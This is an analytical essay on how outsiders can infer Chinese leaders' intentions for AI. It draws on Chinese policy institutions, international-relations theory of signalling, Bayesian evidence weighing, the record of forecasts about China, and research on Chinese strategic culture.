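# What Chinese history and political culture can tell us about Beijing's intentions for AI

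## China's AI policy and the question of intentions

China's leaders have treated artificial intelligence as a national priority since 2017, when the government published a plan to make the country a global leader in the field by 2030. People outside China disagree sharply about what those leaders intend to do with advanced AI. The disagreement matters because American politicians and AI executives use claims about Chinese intentions to decide how far the United States can slow or regulate AI.

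In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow the pace at which its models become more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei also warned that the size of the American lead over China would limit how much the United States could slow down. Days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Amodei had accepted similar reasoning in early 2025, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy.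 He called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies, then looked for a way to have safety rules and still keep the lead.

Many of the people who reason this way do not study China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) recalls many conversations in which someone from the AI industry disclaimed any expertise on China and then defended a strategy that depended on a view of China. Some people who reason this way also have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how AI companies helped spread the idea of a race. It opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Donald Trump's inauguration telling him that America must win "the AI War". A speaker's financial interest is a good reason to check the evidence for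 a claim, though it does not make the claim false.

Chinese replies are no easier to interpret. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, by Zhuang and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), argues that these official attacks were overwhelmingly about the way Amodei talked about China, and only lightly about the idea of slowing down. It disagrees with observers who concluded that China had refused any cooperation on safety. In the wider Chinese technology and policy community, Zhuang and Sheehan found a good deal of doubt about Amodei's motives and about whether the plan could work, but also interest from some influential people. The difference between doubt and refusal matters to an American official deciding whether to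 make Beijing an offer.

### The technology in dispute

Amodei wants to slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work as well as people, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This is already partly happening. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to build its own successors.

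The usual Chinese expression for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean something closer to "general-purpose AI", and Chinese writers often use it more loosely than Americans use "AGI". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden takeoff in software alone.

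An organization can also pursue one of these things without believing in the next. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that heads of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, and has the impression that their companies take AGI seriously as a goal but not superintelligence. This is one observer's impression of companies, and it doesn't show what China's political leaders think.

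### Who makes Chinese AI policy

The party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs, makes policy. The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior Party officials at the top of this system, sets the general direction. Its Standing Committee, a handful of members led by Party leader Xi Jinping, makes the most important decisions. The Politburo has studied AI itself. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* describes a session at which an engineering professor lectured the Politburo on how to develop and regulate the technology.

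The State Council, China's cabinet, sits below the Politburo and issues the major development plans, which the ministries and commissions under it turn into programmes and rules. The clearest guide to these bodies is Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, which tries to work out which Chinese officials an American delegation should meet.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner, and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the leadership apparently also gave it the job of coordinating AI policy across the ministries. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the use of AI in industry and works on technical standards. China had nearly 200 of these standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership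 on scientific strategy and funds large national projects. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI and makes companies register and test their models before release. For years it tested mainly for politically sensitive content, but it has recently begun to look at cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control.

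Two other state bodies have an interest in what the models can do. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to weaknesses in computer systems. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Party's armed force, develops and fields military AI. The defence publisher Janes notes that the current five-year plan prioritises the PLA's move towards "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems.

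Private laboratories build most of China's leading models. They include DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and teams at large technology companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The state can still exert influence over them. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, relay reports that officials in Zhejiang province screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's management, and that some of its staff have handed in their passports. The laboratories also have their own aims. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting cited by Thompson, but his ambition is little evidence of what the Politburo wants.

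An organisation chart also gives a poor idea of who holds power. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, and the science ministry serves another commission under Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee. The leadership never publicly announced the NDRC's coordinating role. Sheehan, who has followed these bodies closely, says that parts of his account are informed speculation because rivalries between them are hard to see from outside. Statements about what "China wants" can therefore leave unclear whose wishes they describe.

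### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan to mobilise ministries, local governments and companies behind the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In July 2023 the CAC and six other bodies published interim measures on generative AI, to keep its output within the state's controls on content while leaving Chinese companies room to catch up with American ones. In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, science, services and government. The United States Studies Centre in Australia describes it as a ten-year plan to build AI into the economy and society by 2035. The Party's Central Committee set its priorities for the next five years in October 2025, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026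 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the plan's aims include widening the use of AI and using "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The draft plan also had a clause on exploring paths to AGI, which Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) mentions after AI agents and robots.

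### What an intention is

A strategic intention is what a state's leaders plan to do with their power, and under what conditions. It is easy to confuse with three other things.

Capability is what China's leaders are able to do. Xinhua reports that China had 2,185 EFLOPS of computing capacity for AI by the end of June 2026, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations a second. The figure gives some idea of what the country could attempt, but not of what anyone has decided to attempt.

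Capability bears on intention in two ways. First, leaders cannot carry out a plan without the chips it requires, and the United States has restricted China's access to the best ones since October 2022. If China does not train the world's largest model, it may lack the hardware rather than the desire. Second, capability can shape what leaders want. Qian argues that China and the United States see different futures for AI because China is strong in manufacturing and short of chips, while the United States has plenty of chips and weaker manufacturing. If Qian is right, a change in China's chip supply could change what its leaders want as well as what they can do.

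An intention also differs from the goal it serves. Goals such as keeping the Party in power and growing the economy can stay fixed for decades while the plans for reaching them change within months, as the rules on generative AI did in 2023. That April, the CAC published a draft that would have required companies to guarantee that all their training data and everything their models produced was true and accurate, which no company could do. Chinese scholars objected in public, and technology companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied in private. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and ChatGPT had just shown how far behind Chinese companies were. The July version was much softer. The leadership still wanted to control online content, but it was willing to give up less growth to do so.

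According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders generally loosen their control of AI companies for the sake of growth when they feel technologically weak, and tighten it when they feel strong. This pattern fits the record from 2017 to early 2025 well enough, but that record contains only three periods, and in all three technological confidence and the economy rose or fell together. In 2025, DeepSeek's success restored confidence while the economy stayed weak, and Singer and Sheehan acknowledge that this made Beijing's next moves harder to predict.

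The third source of confusion is that a government's plans may depend on what others do. A government might be willing to limit its most advanced AI if its rival did the same, but determined to race otherwise. As long as the rival is racing, observers will see this government race too, and will find it hard to distinguish from one that would race regardless. The prediction that "China won't slow down" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker also says what the United States is doing.

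A data centre shows how these confusions arise. Suppose a province builds a large one. Its chips could run models that help local factories design and inspect goods for export, or match faces from street cameras against police records. Joined to enough other chips, they could help train a model that its makers hope will lead to superintelligence. The land, power lines and equipment orders might look much alike in each case, and the owner could move from one use to another without new construction. Counting data centres from satellite photographs therefore measures capability. Learning about intention requires facts that are much harder to obtain: who gets computing time when it is scarce, how many of the chips work together on a single model, and what the leadership has given up to keep the project going.

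### Three questions

Analysts who read the same policies disagree about what China's leadership wants from AI. *China's Next Technology Push*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, argues that the five-year plan is mostly about getting AI into use across the economy, rather than focusing exclusively on the frontier. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research group in Washington, holds that AGI is "now written into China's operating system for modernization", and that the party-state regards frontier breakthroughs and wide use as two halves of one strategy. The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests, since a government can want both, but they differ on which Beijing would put first if it had to choose.

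It is unclear what China's leaders would do under pressure, for example if the country fell far behind, if an AI accident frightened the Politburo, or if Washington offered a deal. There are precedents for both firmness and flexibility. Between 2020 and 2022, the government crippled industries worth tens of billions of dollars, including private tutoring, and accepted the loss. In 2023, it weakened its own AI rules to help companies grow.

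The remaining question is how an outsider could know what Beijing intends. In November 2026 Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's own record of the meeting, as jacquesthibs notes, is short and adds little detail. It might be short because Xi had agreed to less than Trump thought, because Chinese officials wanted to settle the terms before announcing them, or only because such records usually are.

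## How outsiders infer a state's intentions

An American official could ask a Chinese diplomat why China's record of the Shenzhen meeting was so short. The diplomat might not know, might have orders not to say, or might choose an answer that would help China in the next round of talks. Even a truthful answer would cover only what Xi planned that week. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem for decades, mostly in connection with wars and weapons, and they disagree about how much an outsider can learn about a state's intentions.

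### Cheap talk and costly signals

War is expensive for both sides, so two governments in a dispute ought to be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fail. Suppose two states are dividing something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both know they have an even chance of winning, a war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each is sure it would win, each values a war at $80, and no split can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know.

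Fearon argues that each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to mislead the other. A government may exaggerate its willingness to fight in order to win concessions, or hide its strength to keep a military advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and an effective plan of attack. Telling the Russians about the plan might have made them more willing to compromise, but it would also have helped them counter it.

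Ordinary diplomatic statements have the same problem. In Fearon's model, one state announces what it would fight for, and another then decides how much to take from it. If the second state took less whenever it heard a tough announcement, every defender would make one, including those that would never fight, so the second state would learn nothing. Scholars call such statements cheap talk because sincere and insincere speakers alike can make them without penalty.

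On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders expected Russia to talk this way whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". They discounted the warning, and Russia went to war.

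A costly signal is an act whose drawbacks would deter a state with other intentions from imitating it. Fearon lists five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making commitments that a domestic audience would punish a leader for breaking. An act is informative only if its drawbacks are greater for one kind of government than for another. A large data centre fails this test, because governments with different plans for AI might all think it worth building.

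Fearon's five signals mostly show that a government is willing to fight. A government that wants to show it is peaceful has to give something up. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced large cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe without asking for matching cuts. A leader who hoped to invade or intimidate Western Europe would have needed those troops, whereas one who mainly wanted security could spare them more easily. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) makes the general argument that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

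There are exceptions for both statements and costly signals. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) describes how Otto von Bismarck let Russia know in the 1870s that Germany would support Austria-Hungary. Making the statement required no sacrifice, yet from then on Russia took German support for Austria into account. Trager argues that a government can have good reason not to bluff, because a threat may make a friendly state wary. Fearon also accepts that statements can be credible between governments that deal with each other often enough to have reputations to protect. Noam Reich, a political scientist at Yale, argues that truly determined states won't bother with costly signals in a crisis, and that rivals will see such signals as a sign of hesitation.

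When a Chinese official says that AI should benefit all humanity, the statement is very weak evidence of Beijing's intentions, because the official gives up nothing by making it and it rules nothing out. A specific private warning to Washington might deserve more attention, even though it would also be only words.

### Can great powers ever be confident?

Sebastian Rosato of the University of Notre Dame thinks even costly behaviour reveals very little about a state's intentions, by which he means its plans for threatening or using force. *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to those intentions. His paper for policymakers, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), applies the argument to the two countries.

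Rosato first argues that only a handful of people know a government's plans for dealing with a major rival. They want to keep the plans secret, and they can lie if anyone presses them. He thinks this is as true of Washington as of any dictatorship.

An outsider must therefore work from indirect evidence, such as the state's goals, its ideology and its form of government. Rosato replies that goals are hard to identify, because scholars who have the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination. Knowing the goal would not reveal the state's intentions either, because a state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating its rival. He doesn't consider shared ideology reliable evidence, since Germany fought four other liberal great powers (by his classification) in the First World War. He also thinks elected leaders have enough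 control over information to get the wars they want.

Rosato also doubts that behaviour reveals a state's intentions. Great powers seldom disarm enough to prove they are peaceful, because doing so would leave them exposed. Most of them need weapons for both attack and defence, and governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 tried and failed to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. International institutions cannot force their strongest members to obey the rules, so joining one proves little. Past conduct is a good guide only if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances at home and abroad.

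Rosato adds that states have an incentive to mislead, since an aggressor may pose as peaceful and a peaceful state may pose as aggressive to deter attackers. But he considers the future a worse problem than any of these. Even if Washington learned exactly what Beijing intends today, a new leader, a new technology or a shift in power could change those intentions next year. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), a recent exchange about how to study China's aims, one contributor makes the related point that even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its tolerance for risk has grown with its capabilities. Rosato concludes that the two countries will arm against each other out of uncertainty, and that "great power conflict is destiny". If he is right, much of the debate about what Beijing wants from AI is irrelevant, because Washington would have to prepare for the worst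 whatever the evidence showed.

In *Correspondence* (2015), Charles Glaser, Kydd and two colleagues replied to his article in the journal that had published it. Glaser and Kydd had both long argued that a state can reveal its intentions through behaviour that requires sacrifice. It can reduce its ability to attack, for instance by cutting its forces or buying mainly defensive weapons, and an expansionist state gives up much more by doing so than one with no wish to expand. Refusing to cooperate is also risky, since it can make an enemy of a harmless rival.

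Kydd modeled the argument as a game, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests. Two states meet twice, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate. A benign state gets 2 points if both cooperate, 1 if it cheats a partner who cooperates, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if its partner cheats it. A hostile state gets 2 for cheating a partner who cooperates and 1 if both cooperate, and its other payoffs are the same. Neither state knows which kind it is facing. If they met only once, a benign state would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to be benign too.

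Suppose that the first round matters less than the second. If the stakes in the first round are tiny, a hostile state will cooperate to look benign and cheat later. If they are too high, a benign state will not risk cooperating. In a range between these, only benign states cooperate, so cooperating identifies them. With the payoffs above and a 25 percent chance that the other side is benign, the first round must matter between 50 and 100 percent as much as the second. If the chance is only 10 percent, the range runs from 20 to 25 percent. Kydd proved that such a range always exists, however deep the mistrust. But it can be very narrow, and no government could measure the stakes of an arms treaty or an AI agreement that finely. Rosato and other sceptics call this the "Goldilocks problem", and doubt that real stakes ever fall within the range.

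Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players identified each other most easily when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, stayed unsure even after the best signals, and did worse when they trusted each other less at the start. Laboratory players are at best a rough guide to how heads of government behave, but the experiment suggests that signals work, though less well than the theory predicts.

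Rosato also tests his view against history in his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*. It covers periods when great powers supposedly trusted each other, including Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era, and Britain and the United States around 1900. One chapter, *The End of the Cold War*, examines Gorbachev's concessions. In every case Rosato finds that the governments remained acutely uncertain about each other and kept competing for security.

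Part of this dispute is about how much a government needs to know about a rival's intentions. Rosato asks whether it can be confident of them, which a sensible government rarely can be, while Glaser and Kydd ask whether it can improve its estimate. Suppose an American president's estimate of the chance that Beijing would keep an AI agreement rose from 25 to 60 percent. The president would still be far from trusting Beijing, but might now find the agreement worth negotiating.

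### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines what governments paid attention to when they judged an adversary. It draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews with former officials. Its three cases are how the Carter administration viewed the Soviet Union, how the second Reagan administration viewed it, and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War.

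The theory of costly signals predicts that opinions of a state's intentions will change after acts such as invasions, withdrawals and treaties. If people instead judge intentions by military power, their opinions should change when arsenals do. Yarhi-Milo proposed a third explanation, that leaders respond to information that is vivid to them and fits their existing theories, while intelligence services rely on what they are best at measuring. In each case, she checked when opinions changed and what evidence people cited when explaining their views to each other.

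Jimmy Carter's advisers drew different conclusions from the same Soviet actions. By early 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was convinced that Soviet interventions in Africa and elsewhere were part of a "grand design". Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought Moscow was taking opportunities as they came. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion was costly for Moscow, but Carter also took it personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed they understood each other, and he found Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion insulting. Vance still believed Soviet aims were limited.

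Reagan's opinion moved in the opposite direction. He cited the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's political reforms, both of which required sacrifices. He also cited his liking for Gorbachev, whom he met at four summits. He was impressed when people whose names he had quietly passed to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, saw the concessions too but never changed his mind, even after he left office.

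The intelligence services mostly judged intentions by counting weapons. American analysts predicted that Soviet foreign policy would become more aggressive as the military balance moved in Moscow's favour, and the agencies that thought Soviet forces stronger also thought Soviet intentions more hostile. Some of this reasoning was circular, since analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then used those estimates to judge intentions. The British Chiefs of Staff followed German rearmament closely. In April 1938 they judged that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939.

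All three cases concern Western democracies judging undemocratic rivals, and Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whose judgement was correct. The British case is also weaker than the others, because gathering political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job and not the military's. Still, her findings suggest that when someone makes a claim about China and AI, it is useful to ask what kind of evidence they are used to handling. Analysts who count chips will be tempted to infer China's plans from its chips, as others infer them from its nuclear build-up, and a president who has just had a friendly meeting with Xi will be tempted to infer them from that meeting.

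Weinberger and Vance also show that a signal can fail because of its recipient. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) challenges the assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is self-evident. It draws on research into motivated scepticism, the habit of doubting most what one least wants to believe.

### Weighing the evidence

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more likely if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a hypothesis is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

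The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates about China. An analyst wants to know whether a state is running a crash programme for AGI, meaning that AGI gets priority for the state's money, chips and talent. The analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent, and then learns three things in turn.

| New evidence | Chance of seeing it with a crash programme | Chance without one | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
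|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader says that AI should serve humanity | 95% | 95% | 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| A national plan mentions AGI in passing | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| The state pools its scarce chips in a single national computing programme | 60% | 5% | 12 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The leader's statement isn't evidence that the state is prioritising AGI, because leaders say such things whether or not it is. The passing mention of AGI is weak evidence. Nearly all the evidence comes from the computing programme, because a state that mainly wanted AI in its factories and hospitals would have little reason to take chips away from them.

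Failing to find something is also evidence. If the analyst had searched for a national computing programme and found none, the ratio would have been 40 to 95, or about 0.42, and the estimate would have dropped from 33 to 17 percent. It would have dropped by less if the state was good at hiding such programmes.

The most common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose nine provinces issue their own AI plans, and each repeats the national plan's phrase about AGI. An analyst who treated all ten mentions as separate clues, each with a ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the estimate from 25 to 95 percent. But provincial officials copy the wording of national plans whatever the leadership privately intends. Once the national plan has used the phrase, the copies are about equally likely with or without a crash programme, so each has a ratio of about 1, and the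 estimate should stay at the 33 percent reached by counting the national plan alone. The analyst has to judge how likely each new item is, given everything already counted. For the same reason, five newspaper stories based on one leak should count as one story.

Correlation between clues also matters to the argument with Rosato. In *Against Optimism*, another chapter of his book, he rejects the claim that many weak clues can together make a reliable one. In principle they can: five independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 25 percent to 72 percent. His objection is stronger when the clues all come from one government that controls what outsiders see.

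The starting estimate also matters. An analyst who began at 5 percent and accepted every ratio in the table would end at 49 percent, while one who began at 50 percent would end at 95 percent. They could argue about the evidence without realizing that they differ only in their starting estimates.

Richards Heuer, who spent much of his career at the CIA, designed a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses, which follows the same logic without requiring numbers. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he told analysts to list all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then work across each row, judging how well that item fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them doesn't help to choose between them, just as a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. Analysts should then try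 to rule out hypotheses rather than collect support for a favourite. They should also check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong or faked, and write down in advance what would change their minds.

A table of hypotheses about Beijing's intentions for AI would need more columns than "racing to AGI" and "not racing". Beijing might be prioritising the wide use of AI while staying close to the frontier, or it might be letting private laboratories pursue AGI without directing them. Much of the familiar evidence, such as public funding for data centres, is consistent with all of these hypotheses.

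Heuer's method is popular with intelligence agencies, but it has not done especially well in tests. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) compared intelligence analysts who used it with others who did not. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed.

### How good are expert predictions?

The best-known evidence on whether political experts can forecast comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Beginning in the 1980s, Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and he collected more than 80,000 forecasts. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. About 15 percent of the events they called impossible or nearly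 impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not.

Tetlock found that specialists were barely better at forecasting in their own fields than experts from other fields. But undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did clearly worse than the experts, so the finding doesn't justify the firm views that some AI executives hold on China without having studied it. Some knowledge helps a good deal, but beyond that, how a person thinks seems to matter more than how much they know. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, particularly on long-range questions in their own specialty. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better.

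In a later forecasting tournament paid for by the American intelligence community, Tetlock and his colleagues found volunteers who beat the other forecasters year after year. But most of the questions concerned the next few months. In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy had fallen close to chance on forecasts about five years ahead, the length of a Chinese five-year plan.

### Predictions about China

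Some of the best-known predictions about China have failed badly. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer and commentator Gordon Chang gave the People's Republic five to ten years. At the end of 2011 he conceded that he had been wrong, but only by a year, and said that it would fall in 2012. Chang was always an outlier, but David Shambaugh was one of America's leading scholars of the Communist Party when he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2015 that the "endgame" of its rule had begun. Shambaugh set no date, so nobody can say for certain that he was wrong. Both men pointed to real troubles, such as bad loans, corruption and rich people moving their families abroad. These were weak evidence of collapse, because authoritarian governments that last for decades often have them too.

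Others expected trade and prosperity to make China freer. In 1996 Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, made the unusually precise prediction that China would become a democracy around 2015. In 2007 he revised this, expecting the monitoring group Freedom House to rate the country "partly free" by 2015 and "free" by 2025. Freedom House has rated it "not free" throughout.

Former officials disagree about whether American policy rested on a forecast like Rowen's. From the 1970s until about 2017, successive administrations followed a policy, now known as engagement, of building ties with China and drawing it into international institutions. In 2018 Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, two former officials, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the policy had failed because its makers had wrongly expected to move China towards openness and democracy. J. Stapleton Roy, a former ambassador to Beijing, answered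 that engagement had always served hard American interests, and that officials had used liberal language to justify a policy they had adopted for realist reasons.

Americans still can't agree on what their own government expected from engagement with China, even though they have open archives and living witnesses. The sociologist David McCourt interviewed 108 China experts in the United States for *The End of Engagement*. One told him that nobody from Nixon to Obama had thought of engagement as a single strategy, and that the word became a catch-all when people began to criticise it. McCourt adds that saying engagement failed is also a way for experts to claim influence in Washington, which is a reason to check what officials said at the time. In March 2000, when Bill Clinton wanted Congress to approve normal trade with China, he said that joining the World Trade Organization would not create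 a free society there overnight, but would move the country "faster and further in the right direction". He was cautiously forecasting liberalisation, without giving a date, but a president trying to win over doubtful members of Congress would have said this whether or not he believed it.

These failures can't show how often specialists are wrong, because they are famous cases and nobody has tracked the accuracy of all the predictions about China. Andrew Nathan of Columbia University, for example, published an influential article in 2003 on why the regime was proving so resilient.

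The end of zero-Covid surprised people in another way. For almost three years the government had used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to stamp out every outbreak. Xi defended the policy at the Party Congress in October 2022, and many analysts expected it to last at least until the following spring. In November the government loosened some rules, infections spread, and people protested in several cities. Late that month economists at Goldman Sachs put the chance of reopening before April at about 30 percent. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

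Goldman's forecast may have been reasonable, since an event with a 30 percent chance should happen three times in ten. The people who took Xi's commitment to zero-Covid as fixed had good evidence, but their confidence is harder to defend. Xi had sacrificed a great deal of economic growth for the policy, which a leader who was only pretending to care about it would not have done. But he did so while the policy was still holding back the virus, so the sacrifice was much weaker evidence of what he would do when it stopped working.

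## Strategic culture and the Chinese case

Xi dropped zero-Covid within weeks, and his successor could drop much more. Anyone forecasting Chinese policy five or ten years ahead therefore needs evidence about something that changes more slowly. Many writers think China's strategic culture provides it. They point out that Chinese officers still read books on war written before China became an empire, and they use those books to explain Beijing's behavior today.

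### What strategic culture means

Strategic culture is the set of taken-for-granted beliefs about conflict and force that lead a state's decision-makers to rank some strategies above others. The definition comes from Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard. *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston, 2023), the slides for his talk on the uses and dangers of the concept, divides strategic culture into three questions: how common conflict is in human affairs, how far disputes are zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and how well force works.

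A leader who answers "very" to all three expects war, sees no room for compromise and trusts force to settle disputes. Johnston calls this extreme hyper-militarist, and a leader who holds these views should prefer attacking to defending, and defending to making concessions. At the hyper-pacifist extreme, leaders think that war is a rare accident, that both sides can gain from a settlement and that force seldom achieves anything, so they should rank these options in reverse. Most real leaders presumably fall in between.

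The ranking matters because every state has much the same options. China, Russia and Britain have all built forts, signed treaties and invaded their neighbours. If culture makes a difference, it should show in which option leaders prefer and what they settle for when they can't pursue it.

Beliefs that people take for granted are hard to find because nobody argues for them. Johnston suggests looking for stock metaphors (some Chinese writers credit the nation with "peace genes"), favourite analogies, and proverbs such as the Chinese saying that preparation prevents catastrophe. The absence of a plausible claim about cause and effect can also be revealing.

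Johnston divides research on strategic culture into four generations and finds fault with each, including his own. The first began in the 1970s, when some American analysts suspected that Soviet generals did not think about nuclear war as American theorists did. They argued that each nation had its own way of thinking about force. But they counted geography, technology, ideology and past behaviour as parts of culture, so anything a country did, whether it attacked or held back, could serve as proof of the culture that supposedly caused it, and nothing it did could refute the theory. Andrew Scobell, then at the US Army War College, parodied the Chinese version in *Strategic Culture and China* (Scobell, 2005): "Chinese act like this because this is how Chinese act."

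In the 1980s, a second group of scholars treated strategic culture as a language in which leaders justify violence. Johnston objects that a justification does not explain why they chose violence. His own generation, in the 1990s, defined beliefs separately from behaviour to test whether one affected the other. He now criticises it for concentrating on grand strategy and for treating culture as a cause rather than as the setting in which people act. Since about 2000, researchers have also studied national identity, smaller countries, armed groups and cultural change. Johnston finds this work too eclectic and thinks researchers are still too inclined to look for one culture per nation.

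### The Military Classics and the Ming

Johnston tested the idea in *Cultural Realism* (Johnston, 1995). Many historians then believed that Confucianism had made imperial China unusually averse to war. Its officials ranked scholars above soldiers, and its most famous military monument, the Great Wall, was built for defense. Yet the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences has counted 3,790 wars in Chinese history, according to *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (Stevens, 2026).

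Johnston began with the Seven Military Classics, which the Song dynasty brought together in 1083 and used for its military examinations. The best known is Sunzi's *Art of War*. Johnston analysed the texts using cognitive mapping, which draws each claim that an action leads to a result as an arrow. For instance, a passage urging a general to strike before the enemy has finished assembling would give one arrow from early attack to a weaker enemy and another from a weaker enemy to a safer state. A researcher can trace the arrows that end in safety to work out which strategies a text recommends, and in what order. Johnston also studied the words used in the texts for enemies and for legitimate ways of treating them.

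Johnston found that the texts mostly ranked the strategies in the same order, with attack first, then defence, then accommodation. If the rankings had differed, that would have suggested China had no single strategic culture. He calls the reasoning behind this ranking "parabellum", from the Latin advice to prepare for war if you want peace. On this view, conflict is constant, the enemy threatens the moral order, and force is the surest way to remove him.

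The texts also contain ideas that Johnston calls Confucian-Mencian, after Confucius and his follower Mencius. According to these, a ruler who governs well will win his enemies over, and fighting is a last resort. Johnston concluded that officials made policy using the parabellum ideas and justified it with the Confucian ones. The concept of righteous war helped connect the two, because a ruler could present the destruction of a wicked enemy as an act of virtue.

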